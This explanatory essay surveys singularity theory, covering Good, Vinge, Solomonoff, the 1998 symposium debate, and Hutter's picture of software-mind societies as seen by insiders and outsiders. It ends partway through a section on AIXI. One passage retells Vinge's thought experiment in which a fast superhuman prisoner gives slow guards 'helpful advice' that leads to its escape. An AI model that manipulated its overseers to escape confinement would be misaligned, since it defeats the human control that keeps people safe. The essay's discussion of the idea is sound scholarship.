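# Societies of Superintelligent Agents after a Technological Singularity, and Why They Are Hard to Predict

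## What a singularity is and why its society would be unlike ours

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which greater-than-human intelligence drives change so fast that present models of human affairs stop working. The minds behind the change might be computer programs, people with enhanced brains, or some mixture. If there were many of them, they would have to divide resources, settle disputes and make joint decisions, and in that sense they would form a society. People have argued for decades about what such a society might look like and whether anyone alive now could say anything useful about it.

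### From an obituary to a forecast

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a quantity stops being well defined, often because it grows without limit, as 1/(4 − t) does when t approaches 4. The word entered the discussion of technology through *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a 1958 obituary of the mathematician by his friend Stanislaw Ulam. Ulam paraphrased a conversation between them about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not continue in its familiar form.

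The British statistician I. J. Good described how a singularity could happen in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966; later writers usually date it to 1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. It follows from his definition that this machine would be better than people at designing machines, but not that each round of improvement would make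 possible another of similar size.

*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) tied the term "singularity" to superhuman intelligence. Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematical sciences at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, had already used the term in a 1983 magazine article. He thought von Neumann had in mind ordinary progress, whereas he saw superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity. He named four ways it might arrive: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the human brain. He argued that any of these would lead to a point "where our models must be discarded", because the minds driving events would be more intelligent than ours.

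### Three ideas under one name

In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Anders Sandberg (2009) counted nine meanings of the word "singularity" and noted that Vinge's own essay uses more than one. Some of the nine don't require anything singular. For example, accelerating change, which Sandberg associates with the inventor and author Ray Kurzweil, requires only continued exponential growth.

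Applied to a future society, the sense of "singularity" closest to Vinge's is a loss of predictability, which Sandberg calls a prediction horizon. People could not foresee what smarter minds would do, so they could not predict the future beyond the point where such minds took charge. This would not require rapid change, since a single superhuman mind that never improved itself might be enough.

Good's idea of an intelligence explosion is that intelligence quickly produces more intelligence. This process could stop at some physical limit, leaving minds that are far more intelligent than ours but still finite. Whether people could predict anything about those minds is a separate question.

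The word also has a strict mathematical sense, a finite-time singularity, in which some quantity becomes infinite at a definite date. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012) defines it this way in *Can Intelligence Explode?* and adds that the laws of physics will probably prevent such a singularity. Sandberg thinks that few people, if any, find infinite progress plausible. He also complains that the name has led critics to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical, though most of the people they criticise never predicted an infinity.

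Treating these ideas as one causes mistakes. In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he founded, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that accelerating change, unpredictability and the intelligence explosion support one another in their modest forms but tend to contradict one another in their strong forms. His example was a forecaster who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power for a given price, to 2099. If smarter-than-human machines arrive before then, the forecaster is predicting something that nobody can predict if strong unpredictability is true. The smooth curve also conflicts with a strong intelligence explosion, because progress should outpace the old trend once machines are doing the research.

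### How doublings can add up to four years

The idea of an infinity at a fixed date rests on some simple arithmetic, which Yudkowsky put in its shortest form in 1996 and which Hutter quotes. Suppose that researchers double the speed of computers every two years. Now suppose that the researchers are programs and run on the computers they improve. The first doubling takes them two years. After it they think twice as fast, so the next two years' worth of work takes one year by the calendar, the one after that takes six months, and so on:

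2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4

The sum never passes four, however many terms it has. After ten doublings, the researchers run about a thousand times faster than at the start, with a day and a half left before the end of the fourth year. After twenty, they run a million times faster, with two minutes left. At each doubling the speed equals 4/(4 − t), where t is the time in years, which is undefined at t = 4. Only speed grows in this story. Hutter therefore distinguishes a speed explosion, in which minds run faster and faster, from an intelligence explosion, in which they also think better.

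The underlying idea is older. Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, started from a slower trend, a halving of computing costs every four years, and from a fixed budget for buying artificial researchers. Write c for the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, with the human community counting as 1. Write x for the computing power that a dollar buys, and R for the rate of spending. Then:

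dc/dt = R x

d(ln x)/dt = A c

In the upper equation, a given budget adds more researchers as computing gets cheaper, and in the lower one, more researchers make the price of computing fall faster. Solomonoff set A at 0.1733 so that a community of constant human size would reproduce the four-year trend. For any positive budget, c then reaches infinity in a finite time. Cutting the budget a hundredfold delays that date by less than 17 years. Solomonoff gives 4.62 years if a year's spending at starting prices buys the equivalent of the whole human community, 11.11 years if it buys a tenth of that, and 21.51 years if it buys a hundredth.

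Neither man took the infinity literally. Solomonoff warned that infinities in science usually mark the point where the equations fail, and that his depended on costs continuing to fall through technologies nobody had yet discovered. He still thought it very likely that the research community would grow a hundredfold within those eleven years. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, called the doubling series an introduction to positive feedback and said it was not plausible as an actual scenario, since nothing justified continuing the doublings forever.

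The economist Robin Hanson had objected almost at once. Lorrey (1996), in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, a message to a mailing list of technology enthusiasts, quotes him as saying that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky had not shown that computer power would double every two years of the researchers' own time. To illustrate the second objection, suppose that half a year of each doubling goes on building a factory, however fast its designers think. The doublings then take 2, 1.25, 0.875 years and so on, shrinking towards six months but never below it. Growth would still be very fast, but the total time would increase without limit as the doublings continued, so there would be no date at which computer power became infinite.

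More recent versions of Good's loop take such delays into account. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes three feedback loops, which run through better AI software, better chip technology and greater chip production. The software loop has the shortest delay, which is the time it takes to train a new model. Chip production has the longest because it requires building factories. An explosion might need only the software loop, or it might need one or both of the slower loops as well.

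### What counts as superintelligence

The doubling argument begins with machines about as able as human researchers and ends with machines far more able, and both levels of ability need a definition. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system roughly as intelligent as one person, meaning that it performs at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. They expect the first AGI to be superhuman at some tasks, since existing systems already beat people at many things.

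They define superintelligence much more strictly. A system qualifies if it outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks that people care about, which rules out programs such as AlphaGo that excel in a single domain. They imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years, which amounts to hundreds of thousands of years of skilled labour. A superintelligence would reliably do better in a tenth of the time or less. The experts have only the technology and accumulated culture of 2010. Without some such restriction, the standard would rise as better tools made people more capable. In the extreme case, the experts could build a superintelligence and give it the problem.

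This definition compares a superintelligence with an organisation the size of a large company or a whole research field. A single superintelligence may itself be an organisation, since under this definition it may consist of millions of instances of a program working in parallel.

### An election among software minds

High intelligence is only part of what would make a society of such minds strange. Genewein and colleagues list six advantages that digital minds have over biological ones, all of which grow as computers improve: faster input and output, faster internal processing, larger working memory and more exact memorisation, the ability to move between computers, lossless copying, and high-bandwidth sharing of experience. None of these requires a mind to be cleverer than a person, and an emulation, which is a software copy of a particular human brain, would also have most of them.

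Their effects are easiest to see in a familiar institution such as a national election, which depends on facts about voters so ordinary that hardly anyone thinks of them as assumptions.

Our elections rely on the fact that nobody can produce more adult citizens by polling day. Copying a program duplicates its memory as well as its code, so the copy starts with everything the original has learned. Solomonoff pointed out in 1985 that training the first very intelligent machine would be expensive but training the next would be cheap, because its memory could be copied from the first. A voter with enough hardware could therefore become ten thousand voters overnight. If every copy has a vote, the result depends on who owns the most computers. If each family of copies shares one vote, thousands of minds have a single ballot between them, even though they begin to differ as soon as they have separate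 experiences. A society could adopt either rule, but the principle of "one person, one vote" would no longer determine which.

Elections also put everyone on the same calendar. A program runs faster on better hardware, and its operator can slow it down or halt it. For voters who run a thousand times faster than people, a three-week campaign lasts about 57 years and a four-year term lasts four thousand. Voters at ordinary human speed could follow only a small part of what a government running at that speed did.

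Backups would complicate elections, because electoral rolls list the living and remove the dead, and a stored mind is neither. A society would have to decide whether ten million paused citizens keep their votes, and whether a party may store its supporters cheaply between elections and restart them for election day. It would also be hard to decide how to punish a voter who took a bribe and then returned to a backup made the night before, since the restored mind would not have taken the money and would not remember the offer.

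Shared memory harms voting in a subtler way. Part of the case for counting votes is that people with different lives make different mistakes, and in a large electorate some of these cancel out. A million instances that have learned from the same stream of experience will tend to make the same mistake, so counting their votes reveals little more than asking one of them. Sharing does have limits. Genewein and colleagues point out that watching a record of someone else's experience is not always enough to learn how to act, and that only near-identical programs can pool the raw adjustments by which they learn. Ballot secrecy, which depends on nobody being able to look inside a voter's head, is also at risk, because anyone who holds a copy of a software voter can run the copy and ask about its vote.

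People also elect representatives partly because millions of them cannot all talk to one another. Solomonoff described human scientists as communicating through channels of very small capacity, with poor access to the non-verbal concepts in each other's "internal language"; the parts of a large machine would not have these limits. Minds that could exchange their full reasoning might have less use for delegates and debates. They would still need a way to decide between conflicting aims, since two parties can understand each other perfectly and still want the same piece of land. If minds could move between computers, or run on several at once, it would also be hard to assign them to a constituency.

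A society of software minds could restrict copying, set a standard speed for citizens or forbid the sharing of memories. Digital minds also have weaknesses. Genewein and colleagues note that analogue computation could in principle use less energy. They also report Neil Lawrence's argument that people have to form deep models of the world and of each other because they can communicate so little information at a time, and that machines with wider channels might never need to develop such models. They leave open what form a superintelligent society would take. It might be a vast collective of nearly identical minds that share knowledge continuously, or a market of diverse specialists, and an election would mean something different in each.

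### Two questions that divide the views

People disagree about whether runaway growth in machine intelligence would happen at all. The philosopher David Thorstad, who disputes the idea, breaks it into three steps: machines gain the ability to improve their own intelligence, their intelligence then grows at an accelerating rate, and they soon exceed their makers by orders of magnitude. Someone can accept the first step but reject the other two, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last.

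The other question is what anyone could know about the resulting society. Vinge expected very little, because the minds in it would surpass ours. But the difficulties with the election arise because the voters are software, however intelligent they are, so we may still be able to reason about some aspects of such a society even if its members are beyond us. Such reasoning is much better for identifying which rules would break than for predicting what would replace them. The two questions are also partly independent. Machines no more capable than a median human could already be copied, paused and restarted, so a society of them would have the same problem with the electoral roll even without an intelligence explosion.

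## Vinge on why our models would stop working

In his 1993 essay, Vinge gave the best-known argument that nobody can describe a society of superhuman minds in advance. He didn't list its premises, but its steps are easy to reconstruct.

Any forecast about human affairs relies on a model of how people behave, even if the forecaster has never written it down. Someone who predicts that higher petrol prices will reduce traffic assumes that drivers will notice the price and decide that some journeys aren't worth the money. Forecasts of elections, wars and house prices rest on similar assumptions about what people want and how quickly they react. Once greater-than-human minds make the important decisions, the forecaster's model describes people who no longer make those decisions, and more data about people would not fix it.

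Vinge thought the nearest precedent was the rise of humans among the other animals. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection allows. A moth population, for example, gets darker wings because birds eat the pale moths. People can test a plan in their heads and reject it without risking their lives, which he thought lets us solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such tests at far higher speeds would put us in roughly the position animals are in now. A wolf that had watched early humans for years might have learned that they were slow, weak and worth following for scraps, but nothing in its experience would have helped it predict fences, rifles or dog breeding.

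In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge (2005) compared the singularity to the printing press, agriculture and fire, but thought the rise of humankind was perhaps the closest comparison. A medieval scribe could have understood a printing press after an afternoon's explanation, but a wolf could not understand a mortgage however it was explained.

Vinge's argument gives a good reason to distrust models that depend on human psychology, but it doesn't show that all models do. Wolves and people both starve without food, and a wolf that knew this would know something true about us. Formal arguments about predicting smarter agents start from the possibility that some models don't depend on human psychology.

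### A dog thinking very fast

Vinge's argument depends on minds that differ from ours in kind, which he distinguished from minds that are only faster. He called the merely faster minds *weak superhumanity* and described them while arguing that people could not safely confine a superhuman machine. In his example, a prisoner is kept in a house by guards who think a million times more slowly, so the prisoner has about a year to think for every half minute that passes for the guards. Without being any cleverer than they are, the prisoner will eventually come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally leads to freedom. Vinge guessed that such a mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, after living through tens of thousands of years.

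Vinge wrote that *strong superhumanity* would involve more than faster thinking, though he admitted that it was hard to say precisely what. He imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight. If not, and if a strongly superhuman mind is as far beyond us as we are beyond a dog, then extra time would not help us understand it either.

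Vinge thought that most speculation about superintelligence used the weak kind, and that better guesses would come from thinking about the strong kind. The mistake is easy to make because weakly superhuman minds are just human minds that run faster. A city of them would still have rents, gossip and rival parties, and a historian could describe much of it as a human city where events happen more quickly.

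Vinge noted in passing that the result might be different if somebody cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up. Unlike dogs, people with fifty thousand years to study their own brains could perhaps rewire themselves, so a weakly superhuman society might not stay weak for long. The example also assumes that the gap between superhuman minds and us resembles the gap between us and dogs, which his critics later disputed.

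### What he says about the society anyway

Vinge argued that our models would fail, then described the society in some detail. He expected a strongly superhuman mind to be a society in itself, made of very competent parts. It would communicate at variable bandwidth, sometimes as low as that of human speech and sometimes vastly higher. Pieces of a self could be copied and merged, and a self could grow for a hard problem and shrink for an easy one. Even immortality would require change, because a mind of fixed capacity would resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years.

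The fullest picture is in a 1996 essay, *Nature, Bloody in Tooth and Claw?*, which Vinge attached to a later reply to his critics. The essay draws on bacteria, which swap genes across very different types, so that the losers' solutions survive in other bacteria, and on companies, whose knowledge can outlive a bankruptcy. In its post-human world, billions of connected nodes, many of them superhuman, compete in this way, and the losers keep participating. A very large mind might form to work on one extremely complex problem, then break up into smaller minds, perhaps of human size, for jobs that involve moving around or working with poor communications.

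In his 1993 essay, Vinge was bleaker about the human-sized minds. He supposed there would be plenty of niches for them, inside machines or in the lower functions of larger minds. Some might do nothing but process signals. Others might be very human-like, but with a one-sided dedication that would put a person today in a mental hospital. They would not have to be flesh and blood, but they might be the closest things left to what we call human.

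Vinge also thought that our ideas of good and evil assume separate, unchanging minds with limited connections between them. If a mind made a promise and then split into four, and two of the four merged with a stranger, it would be unclear who owed what to whom. He saw the beginnings of a replacement for these ideas in a rule he attributed to I. J. Good, under which people would treat their inferiors as they would want their superiors to treat them. He also suggested rules that would distinguish self from other by the bandwidth of the connection. Under such a rule, two processes might count as one person if they shared every thought, but not if they only exchanged letters.

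These descriptions of the society are hard to reconcile with the claim that it lies beyond description. Much of what they include is safe enough, because it either follows from the minds being software, as the trouble with elections does, or only identifies which of our assumptions would fail. But Vinge also says in the 1996 essay that the new world need not be cruel. That is a claim about how superhuman minds would treat one another, which we supposedly can't foresee, and he reached it by comparing them with bacteria and firms.

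He did the same in 2007. According to the Long Now Foundation (2007), which hosted a talk of his, he doubted that the machines would exterminate humanity, because they would be wise enough to keep people as a backup that works without massive connectivity. When someone asked how long machines would be clever enough to exterminate us but not yet wise enough to keep us, he answered, "About four hours." His point about backups is an ordinary prediction about what such minds would want, though the four-hour figure sounds like a joke.

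### Writing past the wall

Vinge thought that the science-fiction writers who try to work out the specific consequences of technology were the first to feel "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to set their fantasies millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations led to something unknowable in the near future. Even an empire spanning a few planets seemed to belong to the post-human era.

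Part of the difficulty is that novelists can't write down a plan they aren't able to think of. They can manage a weakly superhuman character, because they can spend a month on a reply that the character gives in a second. With a strongly superhuman character, they can only assert that the plan is brilliant and then make it work in the story.

The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Singularity* lists several ways round the problem. In Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), characters in suspended animation skip the period in which the rest of humanity apparently passed through a singularity and vanished. In Greg Bear's *Blood Music* (1985), the witnesses are people immune to the transformation. Charles Stross's *Accelerando* (2005) covers the conversion of the solar system into a giant computer, but the characters who watch it remain essentially human, however often they move in and out of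 software. Vinge also set several stories in a galaxy whose regions, called Zones, allow different levels of technology and intelligence. He explained that technical progress in the Slow Zone levels off within a few hundred years, which leaves room for human adventures.

Iain M. Banks portrayed superhuman minds directly in his novels about the Culture, a rich interstellar civilisation where artificial Minds run nearly everything. The plots mostly follow people, and when the Minds talk at length, as in *Excession* (1996), they joke and scheme much as people do. The main characters of Greg Egan's *Diaspora* (1997) are software minds, and the novel opens by following one of them step by step as it develops self-awareness. These minds are strange in their bodies, their reproduction and their sense of time, but a patient reader can follow their reasoning.

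A story can test whether a social arrangement is coherent, but not whether superhuman minds would choose it, because the author decides what happens. For example, an author who lets characters copy themselves soon has to decide which copy owns the flat and which one is married. If no answer works, the author has learned something about copying. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction notes that writers of post-singularity stories find it useful to include an untypical character with whom today's readers can sympathise, so fictional futures may have more room for people like us than a real one would.

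### The 1998 symposium

By the late 1990s people often discussed the singularity, but they rarely stayed on one part of it long enough to examine it. Hanson (1998), in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, tried to fix this by inviting 34 people to comment on Vinge's version. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and a two-week argument followed on a mailing list. Most people Vinge had talked with before doubted that machines could ever equal humans. The commentators were more often willing to grant that they could, and they most often criticized his claim that superhumans would be unknowable.

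Hanson objected to the comparison with animals. He argued that a goldfish fails to understand people because it seems incapable of understanding anything in the abstract. People have general language and sciences of mind, so they could grasp a higher mind at least in outline, if slowly. If he is right, we are above a threshold that dogs are below, and we can infer little about our own prospects from the speeded-up dog.

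Other contributors objected to the word "unknowable". The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that if nobody could know anything about the world after a singularity, nobody would have a reason to try to make it go well. He thought people might predict a good deal from the values that builders gave the first superintelligence. Michael Nielsen, a quantum physicist, argued that prediction requires only some reason to think one future more probable than another, not certainty.

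Vinge conceded that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. He reduced his position to two claims: that superhuman intelligence looks achievable if technical progress continues for some years, and that it would lead to forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. He called this the mild form of his thesis and said that his intuition still favoured the strong one. But he also saw more merit than before in a more modest picture, in which the self-aware part of a superhuman might be no deeper than a person. It would have extraordinarily good intuition, because an enormous internal organisation would sift information unconsciously and pass it the results. People are already a little like this, since most of what goes on in their minds is unconscious.

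Hal Finney reversed the animal analogy in a mailing-list discussion (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). Insects don't understand people, he argued, but their instincts amount to a model of the world that covers people well enough for an insect's purposes. Butterflies avoid large animals, including people trying to catch them, and lice and cockroaches have benefited greatly from people. We might likewise predict a few simple things about posthumans without being able to follow their thoughts.

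This is a good answer to the claim that we could know nothing at all. But natural selection shaped insects' instincts over a very long time by killing the individuals that got it wrong, and those instincts don't prepare insects for a new insecticide. People meeting superhuman minds for the first time would have no such history of selection to rely on.

Michael Lorrey suggested that the singularity was a horizon, which would recede as people became more intelligent and saw further. Vinge agreed that someone who became superhuman might well see it that way. But he told Finney and colleagues that the word "horizon" implies a traveller who remains the same person. He compared the change to a four-cell embryo growing into a child. The child in some sense includes the embryo, but "horizon" seemed to him the wrong word for so large a change.

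In *Singularity*, a post from early in the exchange, Hanson argued that the real disagreement was about timing. Most people would accept that our world might become very hard to imagine over a billion years, but Vinge thought it would likely take only a few. When Vinge then wrote that his idea left the form of the post-human world entirely open, Hanson gave up with the word "Uncle" and complained to Finney and colleagues that the concept seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhumans. The complaint is fair, because that mild claim is easy to accept and rules out very little. Vinge's stronger claim, that the world would become very hard to imagine within a few years, rests on intuition and comparisons with animals.

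### If the software never comes

Vinge was less certain that a singularity would happen than his reputation suggests. When he ranked possible futures for Finney and colleagues, he put a very abrupt singularity arising from widely distributed computing first, and no singularity at all second. He thought the most likely obstacle was software. His reply to the symposium includes a half-serious law, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the maximum possible effectiveness of a software system grows only with the logarithm of its hardware's power. Each doubling of hardware power would then add the same fixed amount of effectiveness, so a millionfold improvement would add only twice as much as a thousandfold one. Vinge did not claim that the law was true, and he admitted that he had not defined "effectiveness".

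Vinge named signs to watch for. He would bet on Murphy's law preventing a singularity if engineers went on specifying every detail of their programs, but he thought a singularity more likely if the most powerful systems came to resemble animals more than machinery. Developers now train large neural networks instead of writing their behaviour line by line. This is closer to the second sign, but such systems won't necessarily surpass us in every way.

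In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) considered what might follow if the software failed. In his scenario, big automation projects collapse, demand for faster chips dries up, and by 2040 elderly enthusiasts in retirement homes are asking what happened to the singularity. After this "Age of Failed Dreams" he saw three possible long-term futures. In the first, the nuclear powers return to mutual assured destruction and might wreck civilisation in an afternoon. The second is a golden age, in which population falls peacefully, everyone becomes comfortable and very long-lived people remember the distant past. In the third, civilisation repeatedly collapses and recovers, which he feared was much more plausible than the golden age.

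The talk shows that he thought prediction would fail once superhuman minds arrived, rather than after some number of years. He still considered a singularity the most likely future that avoided catastrophe, and said that events beyond it were as unimaginable to us "as opera is to a flatworm". Yet he was willing to sketch tens of thousands of years of human history for a future without a singularity. In 1993 he had offered only analogies for the first month or two after superhuman minds arrived.

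Even about futures without a singularity, Vinge asked "Who knows?" when it came to the most serious risks, because we have only one civilisation's history to learn from. He proposed founding self-sufficient settlements in space so that people could compare their separate histories over the centuries, much as medical researchers follow many patients to learn which habits are dangerous. He expected such settlements to matter after a singularity too, but they would then be "embedded in inconceivabilities".

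## Hutter on how such a society would look from outside and inside

Vinge described the society beyond the singularity mostly through comparisons with animals, bacteria and firms. Hutter asked directly what a society of ultra-intelligent beings would be like, and thought that some of its general features might be predictable. He imagined an online virtual world, such as Second Life, filled with software copies of human minds. These minds are the *insiders*, and the *outsiders* are biological humans who watch the society without joining it and still think at their present speed.

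### What an outsider would see

In an *inward explosion*, the amount of matter in the computers stays the same, and the insiders keep redesigning them until no arrangement of that matter could compute faster. Outsiders could follow events for a while by recording them and playing them back slowly, but they would fall further behind. Once the insiders were living a thousand times faster than people, one day's recording would take nearly three years to watch at a human pace. Eventually the recording equipment would be too slow, and outsiders would have only coarse measurements such as temperature.

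The insiders could slow down and explain themselves, but a human brain can absorb only a limited amount, even when connected directly to a computer. People could add hardware to their brains, but the hardware would soon do most of the thinking, and those people would gradually become insiders. Hutter concluded that after a brief period the society would look to outsiders like a black hole seen from a safe distance, an interesting physical process that they would not recognise as a society.

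In an *outward explosion*, each computer stays equally efficient, but the machines turn more and more matter into computers. Outsiders would have to compete with the machines for resources and would probably lose. Hutter thought outsiders might flee for a time before the expansion, limited only by the speed of light, caught up with them. Computers today are becoming both faster and more numerous, so a real explosion might involve both changes.

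Hanson replied in a blog post, *Hutter on Singularity*, that earlier transitions had no sharp boundary of this kind. Foragers found farming societies harder to understand as those societies changed faster, and farmers had the same trouble with industrial cities, but there was no definite point at which understanding became impossible. He also noted that farmers quickly took over the foragers' land, whereas industry left much farmland alone for many doublings of the industrial economy. If a software economy did not need much land, it might leave outsiders alone too. This is only modest comfort, because an economy that doubles every month completes fifty doublings in about four years. Hanson's examples also have humans on both sides, so they can't show what would happen if one side were much more intelligent.

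In *The Singularity*, a reply to 26 commentaries including Hutter's, the philosopher David Chalmers also expected outsiders to notice more than Hutter allowed, because even an inward explosion would probably affect the world around the computers. He agreed with Hutter that outsiders were unlikely to observe the whole process.

### Would it look like noise?

Hutter supported his conclusion with an argument from information theory. Compression works by finding patterns. A program that stores an English novel can give common words short codes, and it can save more space because *u* nearly always follows *q*. Any remaining pattern could be used to shorten the file further, so a file that cannot be shortened looks like a series of coin flips. Software minds would want to save memory and find regularities, so they would compress what they stored and sent. Hutter suggested that their society might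 look more and more like random noise as its intelligence increased.

Lachmann, Newman and Moore derived a similar result for light and radio in *The Physical Limits of Communication*. They found that the most informative signal a sender can transmit with a fixed amount of energy has the same spectrum as a black body, an ideal object that glows only because it is hot. A receiver who didn't know the code could not tell the signal from that glow, because any recognisable pattern would mean the sender had wasted some capacity. At this limit, one watt could carry about 1.6 × 10^21 bits a second between two one-square-metre antennas a metre apart. The researchers called this a thought experiment and did not show how to reach the limit.

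Both arguments assume ideal conditions. No program can find the shortest form of every file, and the channel that Lachmann and colleagues describe never introduces errors. Real memory and cables do introduce errors, and one wrong bit in a highly compressed file can garble everything after it, so engineers add some redundancy back. The simplest scheme writes every bit three times and takes the majority value, and an outsider would soon notice the repetition. Better schemes are harder to spot, but they still make some bits predictable from others. The insiders could hide this structure by scrambling their data with a secret key, but the data would then look like noise because of secrecy rather than efficiency.

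Interstellar gas would also leave traces in the signal. According to *Interstellar communication. III. Optimal frequency to maximize data rate* (2017), an efficient sender would avoid frequencies that the gas absorbs, so the signal would have sharp edges where a natural spectrum fades smoothly. Even a perfect black body would attract attention, since astronomers found only 17 stars among the 789,593 in one survey that matched one to within about 1%.

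Heat would be very hard to hide. *Dyson Spheres* (2020), a study of hypothetical structures that surround a star to capture its energy, uses Landauer's principle, which gives the least heat that a basic logical operation such as AND can produce:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the computer's absolute temperature, so E is about 3 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature. An outsider who measured a gigawatt of waste heat from such a computer would know that it performed at most about 3.5 × 10^29 of these operations a second, whatever the insiders were using them for. *Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist* (2016) applies the same reasoning to civilisations that span a galaxy. If thermodynamics binds the inhabitants, they give off heat however strange their technology is. The heat would reveal little else about them. From far away it might not even reveal that they exist,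 because waste heat resembles the glow of dust, as *The Nine Axes of Merit for Technosignature Searches* (2019) warns.

Insiders who wanted to communicate with outsiders would have to sacrifice some efficiency. According to *Strategies and Advice for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2021), the usual proposal for making a signal stand out is to squeeze it into a very narrow band of frequencies or a very short burst. Making it readable takes more work. In *An Optimal, Universal and Agnostic Decoding Method for Message Reconstruction*, Zenil, Adams and colleagues (2023) studied when a receiver can reconstruct a message without knowing the code. They point out that even the digits of pi would mean nothing to a receiver who didn't know the number base, how each digit was encoded and where each one ended.

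A weaker version of Hutter's claim still holds. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) defines a measure of how much structure an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. By this measure, a file can contain a lot of structure for a powerful observer and almost none for a weak one. The insiders' records might therefore look random to us even if nobody had compressed them, because we couldn't do the calculations needed to find their patterns. The society as a whole would probably look more like an enormous data centre than like random noise. Outsiders could measure its heat, wiring and traffic without knowing what any of it was for.

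### Twenty years inside, four outside

Insiders might not notice the explosion either. Suppose the extra computing power speeds up everything in the virtual world equally. An insider would think twice as fast, but her clock would run and her friends would talk twice as fast too, so everything would seem normal to her.

The doubling series shows how far the two calendars would drift apart. Each doubling takes the insiders two years of their own time, so n doublings take them 2n years. The outside time is

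t = 4(1 − 1/2^n) years

| Doublings | Years inside | Years outside | Speed at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 times |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 times |
| 5 | 10 | 3.875 | 32 times |
| 10 | 20 | 3.996 | 1,024 times |
| 40 | 80 | 4, less 0.1 milliseconds | 1.1 trillion times |

Hutter pointed out that if the doublings never stopped, an endless future for the insiders would fit into a finite time outside. But the required speeds soon become absurd. An insider born at the start would turn 80 a tenth of a millisecond before the end of the fourth outside year. By then, the computer would be a trillion times faster than the original. If physical limits stopped the doublings after ten or twenty rounds, the insiders would remember a few decades of steady progress and then continue at a constant, very high speed.

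Insiders could detect the speedup if they had a view of the outside world. At 1,024 times human speed, a sentence that takes an outsider five seconds to say would take them about 85 minutes to hear. Chalmers thought the virtual world would probably also contain processes that had not sped up, which insiders could use for comparison. Light, for example, takes about 67 milliseconds to travel halfway round the Earth, so insiders would wait more than a minute for a message from the other side. He also expected better algorithms to bring qualitative changes that insiders would notice.

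The insiders might instead use extra computing power only to add inhabitants. Each mind would have the same resources as before, so its intelligence would stay bounded. The larger population would produce more inventions per outside year, and the society as a whole might become much more intelligent, as an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant. Hutter was not sure that this would continue however large the society grew, and he saw no clear link between the number of individuals making a decision and how intelligent the decision is.

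If a society sped up only its members' minds, their surroundings would seem to slow down. They could think for longer about each observation, which should improve their decisions, but the wait for the next one would also feel longer. A doctor who thought a thousand times faster could consider hundreds of diagnoses before a patient finished speaking. But she would still need two days to grow a bacterial culture, which would feel to her like more than five years. Speeding up only the surroundings would give the minds more information but less time to think about it.

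Hutter expected that a society with no extra computing power would still have new fashions, inventions and perhaps sudden collapses. But he thought an intelligence explosion was implausible there, even if the insiders improved their algorithms.

He therefore asked in what sense an intelligence explosion would have happened if neither insiders nor outsiders could observe one. Chalmers agreed that speed and intelligence are hard to separate. He imagined a being that could do in one second what took hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project five years, and thought it would be at least as far above us as we are above dogs. He proposed distinguishing faster hardware from better algorithms as well as possible, then simply deciding which to call an increase in intelligence. That seems sensible, since the choice of label doesn't change how destructive an atomic bomb built in a second would be.

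### Whether intelligence has a ceiling

Intelligence might also have an upper limit. Hutter argued that in a world consisting only of tic-tac-toe, nobody could be more intelligent than a player with an optimal strategy, and such strategies are easy to learn. Chess also has an optimal strategy, but finding it by following every line of play to the end of the game would take far too much computation. Chess programs can therefore keep getting closer to perfect play without reaching it.

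The choice of scale can make this kind of progress look explosive. Suppose a program's intelligence at chess, I, improves steadily, so that I = t at time t, with perfect play at 1. It approaches this limit as t approaches 1, and nothing dramatic happens. If we instead measure its intelligence as 1/(1 − I), the score is 10 when I is 0.9, 100 when I is 0.99 and 1,000 when I is 0.999, and grows without limit as t approaches 1. This is a mathematical singularity, but the program is playing exactly the same games as before. Speed in the doubling series follows a very similar formula, but there the growth is in real operations per second.

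Hutter thought the original scale was more natural because an increase of 0.001 is only a slight improvement anywhere on it. He admitted that slight improvements might still matter a lot, as in a winner-take-all race decided by a split second.

Outside chess, Hutter used a measure he had developed with Shane Legg, which defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent's score, between 0 and 1, is its expected performance across all of them, with more weight on the simpler ones. Nobody knows where humans fall on this scale. Hutter doubted that we are near the top but could not rule it out. If we are, Vinge's strongly superhuman minds can't exist, and outsiders could understand the insiders by watching them in slow motion for as long as their equipment kept up.

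### A society of AIXIs

AIXI has the highest possible score of any agent, but it is a mathematical definition rather than a program anyone could run. At each step, AIXI considers every computable world that fits what it has observed, giving more weight to worlds that shorter programs can produce. It works out which plan would earn the most reward on average across these worlds, takes the first step of that plan, observes what happens and starts again.

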